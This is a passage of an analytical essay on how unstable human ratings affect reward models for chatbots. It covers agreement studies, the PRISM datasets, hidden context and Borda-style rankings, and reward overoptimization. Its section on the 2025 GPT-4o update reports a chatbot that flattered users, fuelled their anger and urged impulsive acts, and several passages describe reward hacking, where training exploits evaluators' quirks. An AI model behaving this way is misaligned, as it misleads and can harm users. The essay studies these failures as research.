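Another objection is that a better statistical model could handle the problem, for example by allowing each rater and each item its own amount of error. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but think they would miss the distinction between labels that contain no information about the rater's values and labels that contain information that holds only for one wording of the question. They think developers should treat the two differently.

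They seem to be right about this. If many people score a greeting at random, their scores mostly cancel out and a reward model gives the greeting a score near the middle, which costs money but does little harm. If people instead react to the phrase "ignoring alarms", they will err in the same direction, and adding raters won't cancel out the errors. A model with a term for that phrase could still correct the error, but someone would first have to decide that the phrase shouldn't matter.

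They also argue that a standard noise model can't easily explain why inconsistent raters are more permissive. That argument is weaker because it depends on measuring variation within themes rather than across repeated answers to the same question.

### Steady judgements that others don't share

Some judgements of AI output change very little. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. But different annotators agreed only modestly on whether two responses had similar meanings, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

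Each annotator apparently judged consistently, but in a way the others didn't share. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that showing a rater the same item again can't reveal such differences, because a rater who always interprets "helpful" in her own way may agree with herself perfectly.

Agreement rates also depend on how common each label is. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying. Each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 items, and the other for 67. On whether an item was annoying, they agreed with themselves for 73 and 78 items, respectively. But high agreement is easy to reach on a rare label. Someone who calls 8% of items annoying at random will still agree with herself about 85% of the time.

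One of the two raters also called more of the items from 2026 annoying in her second batch (10.0%) than in her first (5.6%), which she labelled on a different day. Her rate was steady within each batch, so her standard may have shifted between them.

Changes can also follow a pattern that an agreement rate doesn't show. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions in the story. Months later, the expert placed the boundaries similarly but labeled the segments differently. The two readings had much the same sequence of functions, offset by one step. The expert's understanding of each story may therefore have changed far less than the labels did.

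A bilingual rater might also give the same insult a different hate-speech label depending on the language she reads it in. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, note that people perceive offensive phrases as weaker in a second language. They designed an experiment to test whether this also affects the labels people give.

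Studies can be compared by how often two answers from the same person differ. For Boerstler and colleagues' divisive comparisons, this rate is about 20%, estimated from the average stability and its spread between people. It was 32% for the chatbot replies and about 35% for Converse's policy questions, although Converse waited two years between interviews. In the table, rates marked A are departures from a person's usual answer, and rates marked B are differences between two answers. Rates with the same letter are roughly comparable. Rates without a letter are not comparable with any other rate in the table.

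| Judgement | Source | How often it changed | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a kidney, when people agree | Boerstler and colleagues | About 1% | A |
| Who gets a kidney, when people disagree | Boerstler and colleagues | 12–14% | A |
| Who gets a kidney, from lopsided to evenly balanced cases | Keswani and colleagues | 6–20% | A |
| Which chatbot reply is better | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 32% after three days | B, but only ten people |
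| How to label uses of antithesis | *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | 16% and 24% for two annotators | B, but with different label options |
| How similar two AI responses are | *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Never by more than one point out of five | No: smaller changes don't count |
| How harmful a reworded request is | Ghafouri and colleagues | 5–24% moved by more than 30 points out of 100 | No: the wording changed too |
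| What score an identical chatbot reply deserves | Ghafouri and colleagues | 44 cases, no overall rate | No: chosen because the scores differed |

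## Stated priorities and actual ratings over two years

A person who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may still know what she wants from a chatbot in general. Perhaps she always wants it to be honest, polite and brief, but doesn't know how many points a greeting deserves. If these general preferences are stable, developers could train on them directly, or at least check labels against them.

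That greeting came from the PRISM dataset, which records both kinds of answer from the same people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants first wrote, in their own words, how an AI should behave, and used sliders to show how much it mattered that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then talked to chatbots, sometimes about anything they liked and sometimes about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect" on a slider that didn't show the numerical score. This produced 68,371 scored replies from 21 models.

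Nearly everyone wanted factual, helpful and well-written answers. Their slider ratings for these qualities averaged in the high 80s out of 100, so the ratings do little to distinguish one person from another. People disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values. Their slider ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies.

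### Agreeing with one's own words

About 22 months later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants for *PRISM-X*. By then, 32% of them used chatbots daily, up from 5%. At the end of the new experiment, they each saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. They could then edit the text, and 46.8% did, changing 121 characters on average.

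Of the 530 people, 488 agreed with their old description and 248 edited it, so at least 206 did both. Some edits only fixed the wording, but others softened, dropped or replaced a rule. Agreeing with the old text evidently didn't mean that a person would write the same thing again.

The question also makes it easy to say yes. Each participant sees her own words with no alternative beside them, and to disagree she has to admit that she changed her mind or expressed herself badly. Many of the descriptions call for honesty, accuracy and good manners, which few people would reject even if someone else had written them. In choice-blindness experiments, some people even defend choices they never made. Researchers could test how much of the 92% agreement reflects participants' own priorities by showing some of them a stranger's description. If 85% agreed with that too, the 92% would be much weaker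 evidence of a stable personal preference.

Kirk and colleagues also compared the topics people mentioned in their 2023 descriptions with those in the 2025 versions. Only one of the 20 topic groups became significantly more common, with the share of people who wanted personalized guidance rising from 42% to 50%. But 282 people, more than half, had left their descriptions unchanged, so the comparison was almost certain to show stability.

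In a blind re-elicitation, participants would answer the original question again in an empty box before seeing their earlier answer. This would show whether they still come up with the same wishes without a reminder. Because many people want similar things, the researchers would need to check whether one person's two answers match more closely than answers from two different people. If 42% of people ask for personalized guidance, two people chosen at random will match on whether they mention it about 51% of the time (0.42² + 0.58²).

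A blind test could also make people look less stable than they are. Someone who forgets to mention honesty the second time may care about it as much as ever. Repeating the sliders would help, because she would have to rate the importance of honesty even if it hadn't come to mind. The researchers could then show her both descriptions and ask about the differences.

The 92% is still decent evidence that most people hadn't knowingly reversed their views. After two years of much heavier use, they could easily have found their old wishes naive, and few did. But the figure is weak evidence that they had a definite set of priorities and kept it.

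### Naming a favourite twice

*PRISM-X* also tested whether participants were consistent within a single sitting. In each of four trials, participants talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and scored each one out of 100. Kirk and colleagues turned the scores into a second ranking. The two rankings had the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% if people had been guessing.

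The passage of time can't explain the mismatches, because people judged the same conversations in the same session. The form of the question seems to have mattered, as it did for the gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on another. However, some of the models were probably hard to tell apart, and a person who likes two models equally may put either one first even if she knows what she wants.

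People's behaviour matched their stated favourites less well. The model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, was also the one they rated or ranked highest only about 30–39% of the time. Yet when averaged across all participants, the rankings, the scores and the prices people said they would pay put the four models in the same order.

Two of the four models were trained on the 2023 PRISM ratings. One learned from everyone's ratings pooled. The other also learned a short code for each participant from that person's own ratings and used it when talking to them. On a 100-point scale, people scored the pooled model an average of 4.3 points higher than an ordinary Llama model, and the personalized model 5.8 points higher. The gap between the two was only about 1.5 points, and they didn't differ significantly when people ranked the models after full conversations.

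Ratings from two years earlier were therefore still useful, so some of the preferences they recorded must have lasted. Most of these seem to have been shared among raters. For example, people tended to choose longer replies, and both trained models wrote longer ones.

Individual training may have added so little for several reasons. People may want much the same things from a chatbot, or their ratings may have reflected few stable preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have adapted to individuals through the subjects they brought up. Or people may have had stable tastes of their own but given too few ratings for a model to learn them.

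### What people ask for and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed the original PRISM data to see whether people reward the qualities they say matter to them. The data covered 29,347 replies scored by 1,396 participants. They compared only replies to the same message, so differences in how generously people scored didn't affect the results.

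The researchers first measured each quality from the text. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalized words. By this measure, people who gave a quality higher priority hardly rewarded it more. If one person's priority was one standard deviation above another's, a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality raised her rating by only 0.09 points more than the other person's, and the true difference could easily be zero.

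The researchers then measured the qualities by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the reply, and this time the figure was 0.93 points. When they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the figure fell to about zero. So people who cared more about safety, for instance, tended to give higher scores to models that other people found safe.

The text measures may therefore have failed more because of their own flaws than because of anything about the raters. Counts of numbers and capitals were almost unrelated to whether people found a reply factual. But even the better result is small. By comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on average, though none of the sliders had asked about length. The measure based on other people's perceptions is also rather crude, because models that did well on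 one quality usually did well on the others.

Participants' specific requests predicted their later ratings better than their stated priorities did. In comments written after each conversation, some participants asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in later conversations, a pattern that their relative priorities on the sliders didn't predict. Chen and colleagues found these requests with search rules that missed roughly four in five of them, so the exact strength of the link is uncertain. Still, it suggests that developers would learn more by asking people about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

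### A preference that six conversations can't reveal

Chen and colleagues next asked whether each person gives a steady weight to features such as length. They used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within one person between conversations.

PRISM participants showed lasting differences in how they weighted five of the twelve features tested, including length, refusals, and lists and headings. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about nine people in 100 prefer shorter replies on balance. The weight varied just as much between one person's conversations, partly because people rewarded length more when they discussed controversial subjects or wrote long messages. Participants gave their ratings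 in short sessions, so "lasting" here doesn't mean over months or years.

The researchers then tried to measure each person's weights directly. They split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each half. The two estimates hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.02.

This is weaker evidence for the no-fact view than it appears, because the correlation between the two halves can be low even if raters have stable weights. The researchers simulated raters with stable weights of the size that the statistical model had estimated, and gave them the same number of conversations as the real participants. For length, the correlation between the two halves was only 0.044, and doubling the stable differences raised it to only 0.133. The median participant had six conversations, or about three in each half, which is too few to estimate her weights even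 if they never change.

A standard formula from mental testing gives a rough idea of how many would be enough. If two estimates correlate at r, and each is then based on k times as much data, the new correlation is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation is 0.044 when each estimate is based on three conversations. Each estimate would need about 65 conversations to raise it to 0.5 and about 260 to raise it to 0.8, assuming that every conversation is equally informative and that the person's tastes don't change in the meantime.

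A third possibility is that a rater may have a stable preference that the available labels can't recover. This is still a case of the fixed-preference view, since enough labels would eventually reveal the preference. But few raters will rate 260 conversations, and those who do may have different tastes by the end. A developer with only six conversations can't train on such a preference, but she also can't conclude that the rater had none.

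The same problem affects attempts to predict people's choices. Without any personal information, a simple model put 65.8% of pairs of replies in the right order. Chen and colleagues tried adding sliders, comments, demographics and each person's other ratings, which improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770. Switching to a better general model, still with no personal information, added 1.11 points. The 0.13 points reflect only what the researchers could learn about each person from a handful of conversations, not how much people differ.

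If people have stable preferences that the current data can't recover, the correlation between the two halves should rise roughly as the formula predicts as researchers collect more conversations from each person. If it is still near zero with 65 conversations in each half, people don't have stable weights of the size that Chen and colleagues estimated. Without such a test, anyone who failed to find a stable preference could say that they needed more data.

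When the researchers used a method with fewer assumptions, they found less than a third as much lasting variation in the weight raters gave to length, and the result was consistent with none. Keswani and colleagues could partly predict where people would waver between kidney patients, but they had 60 answers per session and patients who differed in only eight listed details. Chatbot replies differ in far more ways, and nobody lists those differences for the rater.

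### Reported and observed attitudes to risk

Psychologists and economists have tracked people's willingness to take risks for much longer, and their records show a similar gap between general statements and particular choices. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 panel studies covering 579,114 respondents. Average reliability (the share of variation that isn't random error) was 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks and 0.25 when researchers inferred it from tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

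The PRISM data show a similar contrast. The reasons people gave for their choices correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 between the two halves of their conversations, while the weights estimated from their ratings barely correlated.

One explanation is that choices reflect a stable preference but are very noisy. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that a task may need many trials to measure a person's attitude, whereas someone describing herself can draw on years of memories. Another explanation is that people have a stable picture of themselves and repeat it, whatever they do.

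If self-descriptions and choices reflected the same attitude and differed only by random error, they should correlate at about √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.1 or less, so random error can't be the whole explanation. The two measures probably reflect partly different things.

If that is also true of AI, a person's description of her ideal chatbot could stay the same for years and still poorly predict which replies she would choose. Collecting more labels would give a better estimate of what she rewards, but it wouldn't make the labels match her description.

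## What a reward model learns from unstable labels

Developers rarely know whether a rater's labels match her general wishes, or whether she had a preference at all. They still train a reward model on the labels, and it gives every response a score. What those scores mean depends on how raters chose their labels.

### When more labels help

Suppose the fixed-preference view is right and raters err exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. More labels then bring the reward model's estimate closer to the true gap between two responses' scores. If raters choose the neutral reply about compulsory voting 75% of the time, 100 labels will usually give an estimate between about 0.65 and 1.55, and 10,000 labels will usually give one between about 1.05 and 1.14. No number of labels can determine the scores themselves, because the labels depend only on the gap.

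One recovery condition described earlier was that every combination of texts must have some chance of coming up. No dataset could cover every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar offer a weaker version. They assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and completeness, accounts for everything people like about a response, and require only that every combination of those features can come up. Even this often fails, for example because complete answers are seldom short. If a dataset contains only long, complete answers and short, incomplete ones, a rater who wants completeness will make the same choices as a rater who wants length, and more labels of the same kind won't show which of the two a rater wants.

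The assumption about errors matters too. Random clicks and confusion only push a rater's choices towards 50%, so they shrink the gap between two replies without changing which one the rater chooses more often.

Errors that favour one kind of response are worse. Suppose that raters who read both replies choose the shorter one 60% of the time, but that one time in five they are in a hurry and click on the longer one without reading. The shorter reply then wins only 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). With 100 labels, it would come out ahead by luck about three times in ten. With 10,000 labels, that would happen only about once in 30,000 times, so the extra labels make it almost certain that the developer will reach the wrong answer.

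### When different considerations come to mind

A reward model receives the prompt and the two responses, but other things also affect the label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these hidden context. Their examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, and whether the instructions asked for helpfulness or harmlessness. A consideration that happens to come to the rater's mind would also count.

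When raters' choices depend on hidden context, meaning information the reward model doesn't see, the model provably ranks responses by their average win rate, which is how often each response beats a randomly chosen rival. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up, that labels are unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

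Training adjusts each response's score until the total number of wins the formula predicts for it matches the number it actually got. A response with more total wins therefore ends up with a higher score, regardless of which responses it beat.

This can produce odd results. Of the three earlier replies about compulsory voting, A sets out both sides, B answers yes and gives reasons, and C just says yes. From best to worst, a rater ranks them A, B, C when she is thinking about balance and B, C, A when she is thinking about directness. She thinks about balance in 60% of comparisons and directness in the other 40%.

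| Comparison | How often she picks the first | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Suppose a rater chooses reply A over B 60% of the time, chooses A over C 60% of the time, and always chooses B over C. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so the reward model gives B the highest score. If we set C's score at 0, A gets about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model therefore predicts that she will choose B over A 58% of the time, although she does so only 40% of the time. A chatbot trained hard enough on these scores will give reply B.

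More labels won't fix this, because the 60%, 60% and 100% in the table are already the exact rates. The rater also never holds the learned ranking, B over A over C. She ranks the replies one way when she thinks about balance and another when she thinks about directness, and neither ranking matches the learned one.

Voting theorists call an option like A, which beats every rival head to head, a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on learned voting rules, says that the Borda count is known to fail to choose the Condorcet winner in some cases and that RLHF inherits this weakness.

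The learned ranking also changes with the mix of considerations:

| How often balance comes to mind | Average win rate of A | Of B | Of C | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B, A, C |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | B, A, C |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | B, C, A |

A ranks first only if the rater is thinking about balance more than two-thirds of the time. Her values are the same in every row, but a developer could move her from one row to another by mentioning fairness in the instructions, or by collecting more labels from her when she wants a quick answer.

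The result also depends on which responses are compared. If the developer removes C from the data, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher score. Including C puts B first, even though the rater never prefers C to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* relays a related point from Dai and Fleisig, that an election has a list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can give a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect data. The average win rates therefore depend partly on which responses the chatbot happened to write.

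### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if hidden context acts like ordinary random error, shifting each response's value independently and by similar amounts. A rater who slightly misjudges each response might meet that condition, but one who switches between balance and directness doesn't, because the switch moves A from first place to last and leaves B near the top.

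They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but poorer students benefit greatly from hearing about it.

Suppose 80% of the chatbot's users are rich students who lose 1 point each when it mentions the grant, while the other 20% are poorer students who gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant then helps by 3.2 points on average. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, mentioning it would hurt by 0.4 points on average. In both cases four users in five would vote against mentioning it, so nobody could tell from the labels whether the chatbot should.

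The same could be true of a single rater. If she cares slightly about balance most of the time and strongly about directness occasionally, her comparisons show how often each consideration decided her choice, but not how much it mattered to her. Scores out of 100 might show this, though they are unstable in other ways.

Developers can at least detect some hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. Raters had judged half the response pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the training data didn't include which criterion they had used. In one version of the model, the text of the response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness labels alone, 77% after training on harmlessness labels alone, and 53% after training on both. The drop shows that something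 outside the text was affecting the labels.

Using the ranges also made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful responses. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into responding harmfully, and paired each prompt with one harmful response and one safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. When the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range, this fell to 20% in one version and 13% in another, while accuracy at picking the more helpful response on ordinary prompts fell by about two points.

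However, a wide range doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other or with themselves. A developer would still need repeated labels from the same people to find out.

This mathematics doesn't settle which of the two views is right either. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the hidden context determines the rater's values. That fits a rater whose stable preferences depend on the setting, and a developer could recover those preferences by recording the setting. But the hidden context could also be whatever crossed her mind in the moment, which the developer couldn't record.

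### Experiments with a stipulated truth

Researchers can't measure how far a reward model departs from human preferences without knowing those preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels.

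The researchers then had a chatbot write n responses to a prompt, kept the one that a smaller reward model scored highest, and looked up its gold score. As n grew, the smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after testing values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

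Random error alone would probably not cause the fall. If a reward model's score is the gold score plus some unrelated, bell-shaped error, picking the response with the highest score partly selects for lucky errors. When the errors vary as much as the gold scores do, only half of each extra point reflects a higher gold score, but the gold score should still rise. Gao and colleagues mostly blame responses unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and go on rewarding length even after it stops helping.

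More labels improved the results once there were more than about 2,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured this more precisely, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 labels. The best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of labels. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish.

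Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold scores. The gains still grew in much the same way. This supports the fixed-preference view, because it suggests that training can cope with a lot of error. But the researchers generated the errors from the Bradley–Terry formula, which training also assumes. The errors therefore fell mostly on close pairs and had no consistent direction, unlike those of the hurried raters who always click on the longer reply.

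All of these experiments assume that there is a stable preference to recover, which is what the two views dispute. A gold model gives every response a fixed score, so there is always a true answer that the smaller model can get wrong. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and "the actual human intent". They mention raters who choose responses that only appear to be what they want, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as an example of a deeper philosophical problem. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

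### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness study, took 160,800 human-labeled pairs from Anthropic's public dataset and randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of them. He trained reward models of two sizes on these pairs, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with the original labels.

Wu measured accuracy and reward margin. Accuracy is how often the reward model scores the response that the original rater chose above the one she rejected. The reward margin is how much higher it scores the chosen response on average. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and swapping about 33% halved the larger model's. Accuracy changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

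Wu correctly concludes that developers who check only accuracy won't notice that their labels have gone bad, but a halved margin is less alarming than it sounds. If raters choose a response 75% of the time and 16% of the labels are reversed at random, the rate falls to 67% and the gap between the two responses' scores falls from 1.10 to about 0.71. The smaller gap correctly reflects the less consistent labels, and the same response still scores higher. Even halving every score wouldn't change which response scores highest. During reinforcement learning, smaller scores would carry less weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a developer could reduce the penalty to match.

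With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked about 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on identical labels might also rank some pairs differently, so the swaps may not explain all of the reversals.

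Wu also had a chatbot write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. Picking with the model trained on the original labels raised the average score by 0.335, while picking with a model trained with half the labels swapped didn't raise it at all. But the model trained on the original labels also did the scoring, which favored its own picks, and the experiment again treats those labels as the truth. There is reason to doubt them, since the dataset's creators agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time.

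Swapping half the labels makes them random, so they are a fair approximation of a dataset full of non-attitudes. The smaller reward model trained on them still ranked the responses, and it tended to put longer ones higher (rank correlation 0.39). Its score for the selected response also kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is nearly always above the highest of two. A developer who watched only these scores would think that training was going well, even though the labels contained nothing to learn.

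Random swaps don't imitate constructed preferences well, though. In the example of balance and directness, the rater means every label she gives, and her answers shift in a consistent direction whenever the mix of considerations changes. Wu also tried a less random pattern, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and this did far more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest. He takes this as a warning, since people waver most on close pairs. But he reversed every label in the group, while a rater with no preference between two similar responses would pick the "wrong" one only about half the time, so real wavering should do less damage.

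### The flattering chatbot

Training a chatbot on its users' momentary reactions can make it sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

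The company first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later said that an extra reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. Willison (2025) had called the first explanation "relatively thin". He thought the second was much better and compared it to a good report on a system failure, though both are the company's accounts of its own mistake.

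One explanation of the episode is that users wanted honesty all along and the thumbs-up button gave a false reading, but several others fit just as well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models in roughly this way, as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them "to look preferable" without actually getting better. This assumes that one response can be better than another regardless of which one people approve of. That may be true, but the episode doesn't establish it.

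One explanation is that users had two stable preferences, one about individual replies and one about the chatbot as a whole. A person can enjoy every compliment from a friend and still not want a friend who only gives compliments. A rating button below a single reply records only the first preference. If so, the ratings were accurate, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat them as ratings of the whole chatbot.

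Another possibility is that the people who pressed the button weren't the ones who objected. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". If most users mildly enjoyed the flattery and a minority found it harmful, their ratings would have looked like the votes against the Pell Grant.

It's also possible that nobody liked the final result, even in the moment. Users might have preferred slightly warmer replies, and training might then have made replies far warmer than any they had rated. Gao and colleagues found this kind of failure in their simulations, and it could happen even if every user's preferences were stable.

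Finally, raters may have had no settled preference to recover. A rater might approve of a flattering reply because it felt kind, then disapprove a few days later because she had read about the worst examples of flattery. Both reactions could be sincere, and each could depend on what she had in mind at the time.

The later judgement was not necessarily the true one. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days, so most users had little time to find out what using it long term would be like. Someone who had used it for months might have known more when she judged it, or the chatbot might by then have changed what she wanted.

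OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering chatbot also doesn't show whether users really preferred it. The company was worried about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, which are reasons to withdraw a chatbot even if its users do prefer it. To learn what they preferred, OpenAI would have needed the same people to judge the same replies both at the time and later, and to judge the chatbot's general behaviour separately.

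## What "the true goal" could mean on each view

Even if OpenAI had collected people's judgements both at the time and months later, it would still have had to decide which ones to train towards. Calling one set the true goal doesn't help unless we explain what makes it the true goal. There are at least six possible explanations, and the best reply sometimes depends on which one we accept.

The rater comparing two replies about compulsory voting picks the neutral one 75% of the time when the question is "Should voting be compulsory?" and 40% when it is "Should everyone have to vote?" The wording is part of a reward model's input, so the model could learn to score the neutral reply higher for the first question and the committed reply higher for the second. That would match her labels, but the two questions mean much the same thing, and most developers would want one policy for both.

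### A score in the rater's head

Most literally, the true goal is the rater's latent score for each reply. Developers aim for this when they fit the Bradley–Terry model and take its scores at face value.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks inferring people's preferences from what they say and do is promising, partly because researchers can already build and test systems that do it. But he doubts that more data will make it work in general. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, he imagines a program with a complete record of what a person would do, and he also gives it unlimited computing power. The program has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes all the practical obstacles, yet he thinks it is still far from solved.

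A model that predicts the rater perfectly also predicts her misreadings and hurried clicks, so making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, can only produce a better imitation of her. To do better than she does, a program has to identify which of her behaviour is mistaken and discard it. Christiano therefore calls the error model, which makes that distinction, "the main affair". In the voting example, even a perfect predictive model would not show which of the two wordings is biased.

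Most existing error models are about as simple as the one in the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano thinks these models are good enough for narrow domains like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He expects a full account of human error to be about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour. Cognitive science might eventually provide one, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

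One response is to limit which error models are allowed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. That would explain why a rater clicks on the longer reply when reading both would take too long. The assumption is less useful for the two wordings, since thinking about evasiveness takes no less effort than thinking about balance. The paper also accepts that a single score can represent what people want in fairly narrow settings, such as buying groceries or checking maths homework, where people know how to trade off competing considerations. A question about compulsory voting isn't obviously one of those settings.

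### An average over chosen settings

A developer can avoid defining error by aiming for the rater's average answer over a stated range of wordings, layouts and occasions. Like a true score, this average exists whether or not the rater had a preference beforehand. The developer can estimate it by collecting her answers under wordings, layouts and occasions drawn at random from that range.

Ghafouri and colleagues defend something close to this when they treat a 75% choice rate as a weak preference. But they would first deal with non-attitudes and with changes that only follow the wording or the order of the replies, so they too need a view about which settings should count.

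The winner still depends on the mix of wordings. If the two wordings count equally, the rater chooses the neutral reply 57.5% of the time. If the developer instead weights them by use, and four in five users type the second wording, the figure falls to 47% and the committed reply wins. The committed reply wins whenever the second wording makes up more than about 71% of the mix.

Which reply a rater prefers on average can also depend on whether we average her choice rates or her Bradley–Terry score gaps. Suppose she picks the neutral reply 95% of the time in one setting and 25% of the time in each of two others. Her average choice rate for the neutral reply is 48%, which favours the committed reply. But the score gaps in the three settings are 2.94, −1.10 and −1.10, and their average, 0.25, favours the neutral reply.

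A developer could reply that the range needn't be arbitrary. She could use the settings in which people will actually read the chatbot's replies, weight them by how common they are, and publish the list. That seems sensible for wordings but less so for moods. If most users are in a hurry, the average will mostly reflect hurried answers, and she may want the chatbot to give people what they would choose with more time.

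### What she would say after thinking

Perhaps the goal is then the rater's considered judgement, the answer she would give if she had more information and time to reflect. Philosophers were proposing versions of this idea by the 1950s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky extended it to AI in 2004 with "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this approach as a partial solution, in which an AI system would try to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed, and perhaps work out what they would come to want if they thought harder.

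The idea works best for mistakes of fact. If the committed reply includes an invented statistic about turnout, a rater who wants accurate answers will reject it once she finds out. She still wants the same thing from a reply, so it seems natural to say her first choice was wrong by her own standards.

But a rater can know all the relevant facts and still be torn between balance and directness, and her conclusion may then depend on the order in which she learned them. Suppose she first reads about chatbots swaying voters. She comes to think of neutrality as a duty, and when she later reads a lot of evasive replies, she thinks neutrality is worth the evasiveness. If she had read the evasive replies first, she might have decided that directness was the duty and that the fears about swaying voters were exaggerated. Neither conclusion is better informed, because she would have read the same material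 in both cases.

There are also many ways to reflect. She could think alone or argue with others, for a week or a year, in a detached mood or a sympathetic one. She could use the method she favours now, but she may be torn about that too, and she may later think she chose badly. Using the method she would favour after reflection is circular, because which method she would favour depends on how she reflects. Her approval of the method afterwards isn't enough either, since a new recruit to a cult may sincerely say that the cult taught her to think clearly.

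Imagining the rater with more and more information creates a different problem. A version of her who had absorbed everything ever written about democracy would have little in common with her, and it isn't obvious why that person's preferences among chatbot replies should count as hers.

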